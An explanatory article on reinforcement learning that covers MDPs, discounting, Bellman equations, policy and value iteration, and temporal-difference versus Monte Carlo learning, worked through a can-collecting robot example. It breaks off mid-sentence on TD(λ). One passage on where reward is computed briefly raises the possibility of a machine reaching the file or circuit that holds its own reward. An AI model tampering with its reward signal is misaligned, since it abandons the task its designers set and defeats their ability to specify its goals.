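# Reinforcement learning after Sutton and Barto: value functions, temporal-difference learning and the design of rewards

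## What problem does reinforcement learning set, and what are its parts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. Nobody tells the program which action is right, so it has to find out by trial and error. Researchers have used the approach to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to teach robots to handle objects, and to adjust the behaviour of chatbots.

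Sutton and Barto, two of the field's founders, identify two distinguishing features of the subject in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner must find good actions by trying them, and an action can affect rewards long afterwards as well as the next one. Sutton and Barto also warn that people use "reinforcement learning" to mean a problem, the methods that solve it and the field of study, and that mixing up the problem and the methods causes much confusion. One can state the problem completely without specifying how to solve it.

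The learner that chooses the actions is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step t, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state* Sₜ, and picks an *action* Aₜ from those available in that state. One step later, the environment returns a *reward* Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's experience is therefore the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. The agent picks actions according to its *policy* π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A reinforcement learning method specifies how the agent changes its policy based on its experience.

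These terms apply to many kinds of problem. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, the action is a target temperature and a stirring rate, and the reward is how fast the bacteria produce the chemical. A step need not be a fixed length of time, and an action can be as small as a voltage sent to a motor or as large as a decision to go to graduate school.

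### Reward compared with labelled answers

Most machine learning is *supervised*, meaning that the learner sees examples labelled with the correct answers and adjusts itself until its own answers match. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, by Barto and Dietterich, explains how reinforcement learning differs, using the example of someone with a mobile phone in an area of poor coverage. The person walks about and watches the signal indicator. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk next. In a supervised version of the task, a teacher would point out the best spots in several sample areas.

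The walker also cannot know from one good reading that the search is over, because a place is best only in comparison with others. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking for a name in a telephone directory, where the searcher recognises the right entry on sight. A reinforcement learner has to try inferior actions to learn that they are inferior, and it loses some reward each time. Researchers call this the conflict between *exploration* (trying things out) and *exploitation* (using what one already knows). Supervised learning in its basic form has no such conflict, because the learner does not choose its examples.

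A reward therefore carries less information than a label, but whoever supplies it needs to know less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) compares the source of reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one. The critic doesn't need to see the action either, just as someone can judge an arm movement without knowing which nerve signals produced it. Reinforcement learning is therefore suited to tasks that people can score but cannot demonstrate. According to Barto and Dietterich, anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving more reward for smaller errors, but there is no general way to do the reverse.

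### Origins

The field's oldest root is in animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the Law of Effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if satisfaction followed it there, and less likely if discomfort did. Psychologists came to call the strengthening of a response "reinforcement", which gave the field its name. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a computer along these lines in 1948. Work of this kind became rare in the 1960s and 1970s, partly, according to Sutton and Barto, because many researchers thought they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were building supervised systems that corrected errors against known answers.

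A second root is optimal control, the problem of steering a system over time to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming*, which finds the best decision at each stage by working back from later stages. It needed a complete description of the system and mostly involved no learning, and the computation grew exponentially with the number of state variables.

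Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, had elements of both. It played against itself and adjusted its score for a board position to be closer to the scores of positions later in the game, so it learned from its own later predictions. Barto regards this as closely related to Bellman's method, and was surprised to find no reference to the other's work in either man's publications.

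The revival began with Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, who suspected that individual neurons seek a local equivalent of pleasure and avoid a local equivalent of pain. He thought research on learning had neglected the drive to get something from the environment. In the late 1970s the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess his ideas. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton followed as a graduate student on Klopf's recommendation. They spent the next decade separating reinforcement learning from supervised learning and turning Samuel's technique into a general method of prediction. In 1989 Chris Watkins fully united learning and optimal control in an algorithm called Q-learning.

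Sutton and Barto published the first edition of their textbook in 1998 and the second, about twice as long, in 2018. Both editions are dedicated to Klopf's memory. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the two men its 2024 Turing Award, which is worth $1 million; ACM (2025) described the 1998 book as still the standard reference. Sutton was then also a researcher at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, but he has since left to found his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026).

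### The Markov decision process and a robot that collects cans

The field took its mathematical model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), from optimal control. Bellman introduced it in 1957. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a set of possible rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. Standard theory assumes that the agent knows p, but in reinforcement learning, as ACM points out, the agent may know neither how the environment behaves nor how it assigns rewards.

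"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Sutton and Barto advise treating this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A photograph of a chessboard does not meet this requirement, for instance, because it does not show whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

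Sutton and Barto's main small example is a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, inspired by a real machine that Jonathan Connell built. The agent makes only the high-level decisions and sees only the battery level, so there are two states, *high* and *low*. In either state the robot can *search* for cans or *wait* for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also go home and *recharge*. Each can earns a reward of 1. The expected number of cans per step is r_search while searching and r_wait while waiting, and r_search is larger.

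Searching drains the battery. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β. With probability 1 − β the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3, a *penalty* of 3. These are all the transitions that can occur:

| Battery | Action | Next battery level | Probability | Expected reward |
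|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The robot collects no cans and ends with a full battery whether it is rescued or goes home to recharge, so running flat is worse than recharging in time only by the 3-unit penalty. Whether searching on a low battery is worth the risk depends on α, β, the two collection rates, and how much weight the agent gives to cans it might collect later.

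### Return and discounting

The agent tries to maximise the expected return. The *return*, Gₜ, summarises all the rewards after step t, and the expected return is its average over all possible random outcomes.

For some tasks a plain sum will serve. A game of chess or a run through a maze comes to an end, after which the agent starts afresh; Sutton and Barto call each such run an *episode* and the task *episodic*. The can-collecting robot has a *continuing* task, with no natural end. There a plain sum fails, because an agent that earns 1 on every step for ever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 2. The usual remedy is to shrink each reward according to its delay:

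Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. A reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, a rescue ten steps away adds about −1.16 to the robot's return instead of −3. With γ = 0.5 it adds roughly −0.006, which gives the robot almost no reason to avoid it, so the choice of γ is part of how the designer specifies the goal.

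Everything after the first term of the sum is γ times the return from the next step, so

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

This relation makes returns easy to compute backwards. In one of the book's exercises, γ is 0.5 and an episode yields the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return just before the last reward is 2. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

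The same relation gives the return for an agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. The rewards still to come are the same at every step, so Gₜ and Gₜ₊₁ are the same number G, and G = 1 + γG. If γ is less than 1, then G = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. As long as the rewards are bounded, discounting keeps the return finite however long the task runs.

Some tasks can be treated as either episodic or continuing. An agent that balances a pole on a moving cart can treat each attempt as an episode and receive a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. It can also treat the task as continuing and receive −1 at each fall, with future rewards discounted. In both versions, the agent maximises its return by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

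### Where the reward comes from, and what it leaves out

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's casing. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles are also part of the environment. The reward computation has to lie outside the agent because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary limits the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find it hard to earn, just as a person can understand perfectly how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. The boundary is a rule for drawing up the model and does not by itself prevent a physical machine from reaching the circuit or file that holds its reward.

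Defining the task by a single number is a strong commitment, which Sutton named the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can, in Sutton's words, "be well thought of as" maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)", where a scalar is a single number. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004, and the textbook credits the suggestion to the computer scientist Michael Littman. The hypothesis is disputed. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find that it holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's questionable assumptions.

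Even when a reward expresses the goal perfectly, the immediate reward is a poor guide to the next action. Recharging gives the robot no immediate reward, while waiting gives it r_wait, so a robot that considered only the next reward would never recharge if waiting brought in any cans at all. Recharging is worthwhile because of what the robot can do afterwards with a full battery. Sutton and Barto define the *value* of a state as the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. A state can bring a low immediate reward and still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it, and the reverse can also happen. Values are predictions of reward, so they could not exist without rewards, but a sensible agent chooses its actions by value. The environment supplies only the rewards, one step at a time, and the agent has to work out the values itself.

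## What is a value function, and how is it computed?

The rewards that follow a state depend on what the agent does, so a state has a value only relative to a policy. The *state value* v_π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The *action value* q_π(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, whether or not that follows π, and follows π from then on. Both v_π, which assigns a number to every state, and q_π, which assigns one to every state-action pair, are *value functions*. If q_π(s, a) is larger than v_π(s), the agent would have a higher expected return if it departed from π once to take action a in state s.

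Sutton and Barto use a grid of 25 cells to show how much a cell's value depends on the policy. The agent moves one cell at a time, and an attempt to leave the grid earns a reward of −1. Any action in cell A, a special cell in the top row, earns 10 and moves the agent to the bottom row, four cells below A. A second special cell earns 5 in a similar way, and all other moves earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random. This is less than the immediate reward of 10, because random moves from the bottom row often run into the edge. An agent that always walks straight back to A earns 10 on every fifth step, so A is worth 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or 24.4, to that agent.

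### The Bellman equation

Nobody can compute the value of a state in a continuing task by adding up every possible future, because the futures never end. The relation Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ offers a way round this. Take the average of both sides over everything that can happen when the agent starts in s and follows π. The left side becomes v_π(s). On the right, the average return from the next state is the value of that state, because in an MDP the future depends on the state the agent has reached and not on how it got there. The value of a state is therefore the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Written out in full, this is the *Bellman equation* for v_π:

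v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γv_π(s′))

The outer sum weights each action by its probability under the policy. The inner sum, which equals q_π(s, a), weights each combination of next state and reward by the probability that the environment returns it.

There is one such equation for each state, so an MDP with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns. The can-collecting robot has only two states. Suppose that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8, that a search on a low battery avoids draining it with probability 0.6, that searching earns 2 and waiting earns 1, that the rescue penalty is 3, and that γ is 0.9. Take the policy of searching when the battery is high and waiting when it is low. Its two equations are

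v(low) = 1 + 0.9 v(low)

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 (0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low))

The first equation gives v(low) = 10, and the second then gives v(high) = 3.8/0.28, or about 13.57. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that equations of this kind have exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1.

### Optimal values and one-step choices

The *optimal value* v∗(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves in state s, and q∗(s, a) is the largest expected return available after taking action a in s. In a finite MDP, at least one policy achieves v∗ in every state at once, and any such policy is called *optimal*. At least one optimal policy uses neither chance nor memory of earlier states, so the search can be limited to policies that assign one fixed action to each state.

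An optimal policy takes the best available action in each state, so the average over actions in the Bellman equation becomes a maximum:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γv∗(s′))

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. The maximum makes it nonlinear, but it still has a unique solution when γ is below 1. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that a policy with one fixed action per state is optimal if and only if its values satisfy this equation. We can therefore test whether such a policy is optimal by computing its values and checking in each state whether taking a different action once would do better.

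A policy that is greedy with respect to v∗ is optimal. A *greedy* procedure picks whatever looks best in the short term, and it often goes wrong because it ignores later consequences. This policy also looks only one step ahead, but it scores each action by the next reward plus γ times the optimal value of the next state, which already includes all the rewards that can follow. If a policy π always picks an action that achieves the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, then v∗ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for π. The only solution to that equation is v_π, so v_π equals v∗ and π is optimal.

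An agent that knows v∗ still needs the probabilities p to look one step ahead. With q∗ it can pick the action with the largest value, without using p or looking ahead, but it needs a longer table, with an entry for every action in every state.

### The robot's best policy

With the numbers above, the robot's best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Recharging earns nothing and leads to a full battery, so the Bellman equations for this policy are

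v(low) = 0.9 v(high)

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 (0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low))

Substituting the first into the second gives v(high) = 2 + 0.882 v(high). Hence v(high) = 2/0.118, or about 16.95, and v(low) is about 15.25. To confirm that the policy is optimal, the next table scores every action in both states using these values:

| Battery | Action | Expected next reward | 0.9 × expected value of next state | Total |
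|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 2 | 14.95 | 16.95 |
| high | wait | 1 | 15.25 | 16.25 |
| low | search | 0 | 14.34 | 14.34 |
| low | wait | 1 | 13.73 | 14.73 |
| low | recharge | 0 | 15.25 | 15.25 |

Searching has the highest total when the battery is high, and recharging has the highest total when it is low. No single change of action improves on this policy, so its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy is optimal. The totals are the robot's optimal action values, q∗.

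On a low battery, waiting earns 1 more than recharging straight away, but it leaves the battery low. A low battery is worth about 1.7 less than a high one, or about 1.5 less after discounting, which outweighs the extra can. Searching on a low battery has an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as recharging. Searching is still worse because it leads to a high battery only 40% of the time, through a rescue, while recharging always does.

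If the robot's chance of getting through a search on a low battery were above about 0.86 instead of 0.6, searching would be the best action in that state too. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the same robot problem exactly with different rewards and found a similar switch as this probability rose. The size of the rescue penalty can also change the best policy, as the section on penalties explains.

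### Policy evaluation and policy improvement

The robot problem was easy because the best policy was a natural guess. The robot has two possible actions when its battery is high and three when it is low, so there are only six policies to compare. With k actions in each of n states, there are kⁿ policies, so three actions in each of 30 states give about 200 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by using the values of one policy to find a better one.

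The first step, *policy evaluation*, computes v_π for the current policy. One can solve the linear equations directly, as above, or start with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation. The second step, *policy improvement*, makes a new policy that is greedy with respect to v_π. *Policy iteration* alternates the two steps until the policy stops changing.

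Suppose the robot starts with the policy that maximises its immediate reward, which is to search on a high battery and wait on a low one. Under this policy, the high state has a value of 13.57 and the low state a value of 10. On a low battery, recharging once and then returning to the old policy would bring 0.9 × 13.57, or about 12.21, which is more than the 10 from waiting or the 10.29 from searching. On a high battery, searching remains the best choice. The improved policy therefore searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, and the values rise to 16.95 and 15.25. The next round changes nothing, so the process stops at the optimal policy.

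Recharging looked better than waiting when the robot did it once and then went back to the old policy. The *policy improvement theorem* guarantees that doing it every time is at least as good. Suppose that, in every state s, taking the action that a new policy π′ recommends and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout, so that q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s). Then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state. To prove this, let the agent follow π′ for one step and π afterwards. By assumption, its expected return is at least v_π(s). Now let it follow π′ for a second step before going back to π. The same assumption, applied to the state it has reached, means that this change cannot lower the expected return either. Repeating the argument gives

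v_π(s) ≤ E(R₁ + γv_π(S₁)) ≤ E(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²v_π(S₂)) ≤ …

where E is the average for an agent that starts in s at time 0 and follows π′. After n steps, the term that still involves π has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is the expected return of following π′ forever, v_π′(s).

A greedy policy always meets the theorem's condition, because it picks the action with the largest q_π(s, a). If the new policy is no better than the old one in any state, its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so both policies are optimal. Otherwise, it is strictly better in at least one state. There are only finitely many policies, so the process must end, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that it ends with an exactly optimal policy.

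Policy iteration often ends quickly. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a car rental firm has two sites that hold up to 20 cars each, which makes 441 states. Each rental earns $10, and moving a car between sites overnight costs $2. Starting from a policy of never moving cars, policy iteration reached an optimal policy after four improvements.

Policy iteration can be much slower in the worst case. Sutton and Barto wrote that dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in time at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. This is true of policy iteration for any fixed discount factor, but Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, show that it is false if γ can be arbitrarily close to 1. They built MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state, in which the successive policies follow the sequence of a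 binary counter, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The gap between γ and 1 also shrinks exponentially with the number of states in these examples, so they give no reason to expect such growth at ordinary discount factors.

### Value iteration and why it converges

Evaluating each policy fully is wasteful if a rough evaluation would lead to the same improvement. *Value iteration* cuts the evaluation to a single pass over the states, called a *sweep*, and combines it with the improvement step. It turns the Bellman optimality equation into an update rule:

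vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γvₖ(s′))

Each new estimate is computed partly from other estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. Starting from zero, value iteration produces these estimates for the robot:

| Sweeps completed | Estimate for high | Estimate for low | Greedy action on low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | wait |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | wait |
| 2 | 3.62 | 1.90 | recharge |
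| 3 | 4.95 | 3.26 | recharge |
| 10 | 11.21 | 9.51 | recharge |
| 50 | 16.86 | 15.17 | recharge |

The greedy policy is already optimal after two sweeps, although both estimates are still more than 13 too low. The choice between waiting and recharging depends on the gap between the two values, which is about 1.7 by then.

The estimates converge because every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, the expected next reward is the same under both sets. The rest of the score is γ times a weighted average of the next states' values, and that average can differ by at most d, so the two scores differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the difference, because the largest number in a list cannot change by more than the biggest change to any entry. *Dynamic Programming* (2024)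 uses a bound of this kind in its own proof. After one sweep, the two sets of estimates therefore differ by at most γd.

Mathematicians call an update with this property a *contraction*. A sweep leaves v∗ unchanged, so if one of the two sets is v∗, the other moves closer to it with every sweep. After k sweeps, its largest error is at most γᵏ times the original. The same argument, without the maximum over actions, shows that repeated policy evaluation converges to v_π. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) gives proofs that a computer can check line by line, both for value iteration's convergence and for the policy improvement theorem.

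For the robot, the largest error starts at 16.95 and falls below 0.01 after 71 sweeps. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 sweeps when γ is 0.9 but about 229 when γ is 0.99, so making an agent more far-sighted requires more computation. At γ = 1 the argument no longer guarantees convergence, and the robot's estimates would grow forever, though undiscounted methods can still work in episodic tasks.

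In practice, one has to stop after finitely many sweeps and use imperfect values. Belomestny and colleagues note that if every estimate is within ε of the correct value, a greedy policy falls short of the optimal value by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in any state. That is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99. Calculating ε requires v∗, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a usable stopping rule that replaces ε in the formula with the largest change the last sweep made to any estimate. If the robot's last sweep changed each estimate by at most 0.01, its greedy policy is within 0.18 of optimal. These are worst-case limits, and the robot example shows that a policy can be optimal long before they guarantee it.

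Value iteration and policy iteration are both forms of what Sutton and Barto call *generalised policy iteration*. One process moves the values towards those of the current policy, and another makes the policy greedier with respect to the current values. Changing the policy makes the old values wrong, and changing the values can mean that the policy is no longer greedy. If both processes stop making changes, the policy is greedy with respect to its own values and is therefore optimal. Sutton and Barto fit almost all reinforcement learning methods into this scheme, including those that learn from experience.

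### What these methods require

A sweep updates every state, so the computation needed for dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Exact computation is still possible for some large problems, such as a small version of the game 2048, in which a player slides and merges numbered tiles. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (Kaneko and Yamashita, 2025) computed optimal values for every reachable position on a board of 12 cells, one row smaller than the usual board. There are about 1.15 trillion such positions, and the computation took about 65 hours on a 16-core processor. The best possible strategy scores an average of 50,724 points from the most common starting positions.

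That was possible because the sum of the tiles on the board rises after every turn, so no position can recur. Kaneko and Yamashita could start with the highest sums and work backwards, computing each value once and keeping only a few groups of positions in memory at a time. The number of positions still grows steeply with the size of the board. The version with nine cells has about 49 million, and adding three cells multiplied that number by more than 20,000. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and a single sweep through them at the average speed of the 2048 computation would take roughly 600,000 years.

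*Asynchronous* dynamic programming updates states in any order, without full sweeps. A program can then concentrate on the states that the agent is likely to meet, which often gives a good policy much sooner. When γ is below 1, the values are still guaranteed to converge to v∗ as long as the program never permanently stops updating any state.

Even with a faster computer, policy iteration and value iteration both need a known model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because every update uses the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a). The rules of 2048 specify these exactly, but the office robot isn't given its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. For a robot hand turning an object, or a program talking to a customer, it is hard even to list the possible next states, let alone their probabilities. The state must also be Markov, or the Bellman equation does not hold. Most real tasks fail at least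 one of these requirements, so reinforcement learning usually uses approximate values, which an agent can estimate from the states and rewards it encounters.

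## How does temporal-difference learning estimate values from experience?

An agent that does not know the probabilities p can still follow its policy and observe the results. At each step it observes a state, the reward that followed and the next state, which together form one sample of what the Bellman equation averages over. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, uses each sample to correct the estimated value of the state the agent has just left. Sutton and Barto consider it the most central and original idea in reinforcement learning.

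Suppose that the policy π stays fixed and that the agent keeps a table V, with an estimate of v_π for every state. The simplest TD method, *TD(0)*, makes this update after each step:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α (Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ))

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old entry in the table. The *target*, Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), is a second estimate of the value of Sₜ, made one step later, when the agent has seen the next reward and state. The *TD error*, δₜ, is the target minus the old estimate. It is positive when the step went better than the old estimate implied and negative when it went worse. The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the target. With α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way.

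Take the can-collecting robot again, with γ = 0.9 and the policy of searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one. This time the robot does not know how likely a search is to drain its battery. Both estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and every search earns exactly 2. Three steps might go as follows:

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Target | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
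| high, search | 2 | high | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | V(high) = 1 |
| high, search | 2 | low | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | V(high) = 1.5 |
| low, recharge | 0 | high | 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 1.35 − 0 = 1.35 | V(low) = 0.675 |

Recharging earned no reward, but the estimate for a low battery still rose, because recharging led to a state that already had a positive estimate. This is bootstrapping. Value iteration also bootstraps, but it uses p to average over every possible next state, while TD(0) uses only the next state that occurred.

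The correct values for this policy are 16.95 and 15.25. Even with these values in the table, single steps produce TD errors. A search that leaves the battery high (probability 0.8) gives an error of about 0.31, and one that drains it (probability 0.2) gives about −1.22, so the average error is zero. The Bellman equation is equivalent to requiring an average TD error of zero in every state, and v_π is the only set of values that meets this requirement.

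### Waiting for the outcome instead

*Monte Carlo* methods also learn from experience, but they wait until the end of the episode and use the actual return as the target:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α (Gₜ − V(Sₜ))

Sutton and Barto compare the two methods using a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey and revises the prediction along the way, because of rain, a fast stretch of highway and a slow truck. The journey takes 43 minutes. Here the "reward" is the time each leg takes, there is no discounting, and the value of a state is the expected time still to go. The table shows the errors that each method would try to correct:

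| Situation | Predicted minutes to go | Actual minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | 43 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 35 | 38 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 15 | 23 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 10 | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

TD and Monte Carlo differ most in how they update the prediction made at the car. TD lowers it because the highway was quicker than expected, while Monte Carlo raises it because the truck later made the whole journey longer than predicted. If the truck was just bad luck, TD's update is more sensible, since it uses the delay to adjust a later prediction instead.

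Each Monte Carlo error in the table is the sum of the TD errors from that row down. For the first row, 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 13. With discounting, the general rule is

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

as long as the estimates do not change during the episode. A TD error is therefore one step's share of the total surprise.

TD can also start learning sooner. A driver stuck in a traffic jam after 25 minutes already knows that the original 30-minute prediction was too low, and TD can correct it immediately, while a Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the driver gets home. Monte Carlo learning would never update the can-collecting robot's estimates, because the robot's task has no end and so its full return never becomes available.

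Bootstrapping also lets an agent reuse what it knows. In Sutton and Barto's example, the driver moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. The driver already has good predictions from the highway onwards, so one trip from the new office to the highway entrance gives a good target for the new office. A Monte Carlo target would include all the random delays of the rest of the journey.

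### The random walk

Sutton and Barto used a row of five states, A to E, to test which method learns more accurately. Every episode starts in the middle state, C, and moves one state left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. Leaving on the right earns a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Without discounting, the value of a state is the probability of leaving on the right from that state. Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values rise in equal steps from A to E: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

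All the estimates began at 0.5. In the run the book plots, the first episode changed only the estimate for A. Every move between two states gave a TD error of 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The last move, off the left end, gave 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, since the value after the end of an episode is always 0. With α = 0.1, the estimate for A fell to 0.45. Later episodes spread such changes to the other states' estimates, and after 100 episodes the estimates were close to the true values.

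Sutton and Barto then averaged the error over the five states and over 100 runs, using several step sizes for each method. TD's error was consistently lower than Monte Carlo's, partly because its targets vary less. Once the estimates are nearly right, a TD target for C is about 1/3 or 2/3, which is 1/6 away from the correct value of 1/2. A Monte Carlo target for C is always 0 or 1, which is 1/2 away.

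The comparison used only a handful of step sizes, and the result could depend on that choice. A second experiment avoided this problem by using *batch* updating. After each new episode, the program went through all the episodes so far repeatedly, with a small step size, until the estimates stopped changing. The final estimates then depended only on the data and the method. TD still had the lower error. This is surprising because batch Monte Carlo gives each state the average of the returns that followed it, which minimizes the mean squared error on the observed returns.

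### Eight episodes and two answers

A smaller example shows how TD can do better than the estimates that best fit the data. Suppose we observed eight episodes of an unknown process with two states, A and B. One episode started in A, moved to B with a reward of 0, and ended with another reward of 0. The other seven started in B and ended immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

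Both methods give B the value 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B were followed by a reward of 1. For A, batch Monte Carlo gives 0, since the only return observed from A was 0. Batch TD gives A the value 3/4, because the only step out of A has a TD error of 0 + V(B) − V(A), and repeated updates change V(A) until it equals V(B).

The Monte Carlo answer has no error on the one observed return from A. The TD answer matches the value given by a model built from the data, in which A always leads to B and B earns 1 three-quarters of the time. Sutton and Barto show that, in general, batch TD(0) finds the values that would be exactly right if the observed transition frequencies and average rewards were the true ones. Statisticians call the model with these frequencies and averages the *maximum-likelihood* model, because it is the Markov model that gives the observed data the highest probability.

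If the process is Markov, the probability of each reward after B is the same whether the episode started in A or in B. The seven other episodes are then evidence about A as well, and the TD answer should predict future returns better. The single return of 0 from A is weak evidence against the TD answer, because a process with these frequencies would produce a return of 0 a quarter of the time.

If the process is not Markov, the Monte Carlo answer may be the right one. Episodes that pass through A might always end in 0, for a reason that the label "B" doesn't capture. TD's estimate for A would not reflect this, however many episodes it used, because it depends only on the value of B. TD's advantage therefore depends on the state being Markov, and Sutton and Barto note that Monte Carlo methods may do better when it is not, because they do not bootstrap.

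TD also reaches its answer efficiently. For a process with n states, storing the maximum-likelihood model can take about n² numbers, and solving it by conventional methods takes about n³ steps of computation. TD(0) stores only n estimates and goes over the data repeatedly. For the 441 states of the car rental problem, it stores 441 numbers instead of up to 194,481.

### Between one step and the whole episode

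An agent can also wait for a few rewards before it falls back on an estimate. The *n-step return* uses n actual rewards and then the estimated value of the state reached:

Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step return is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is large enough to reach the end of the episode.

The choice of n trades *bias* against *variance*. A target is biased if its average differs from the correct value, and it has high variance if it varies widely around its average. At the start of the random walk, the one-step target for B is always 0.5, because both of B's neighbours start with that estimate. The correct value is 1/3, so the target is biased but has no variance. The Monte Carlo return from B is correct on average, but it has high variance because each return is either 0 or 1.

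A larger n reduces the influence of wrong estimates. For any state, the average n-step return is off by at most γⁿ times the largest error in the current table. When γ is 0.9, this limit is 90% of that error for n = 1 and about 35% for n = 10. However, a larger n also means that the target includes more random rewards and transitions, and the agent has to wait longer for it. On a random walk with 19 states, Sutton and Barto tried values of n from 1 to 512, and intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first 10 episodes.

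*TD(λ)* blends all the n-step returns instead of choosing one. Its target, the *λ-return*, is a weighted average in which the weights shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

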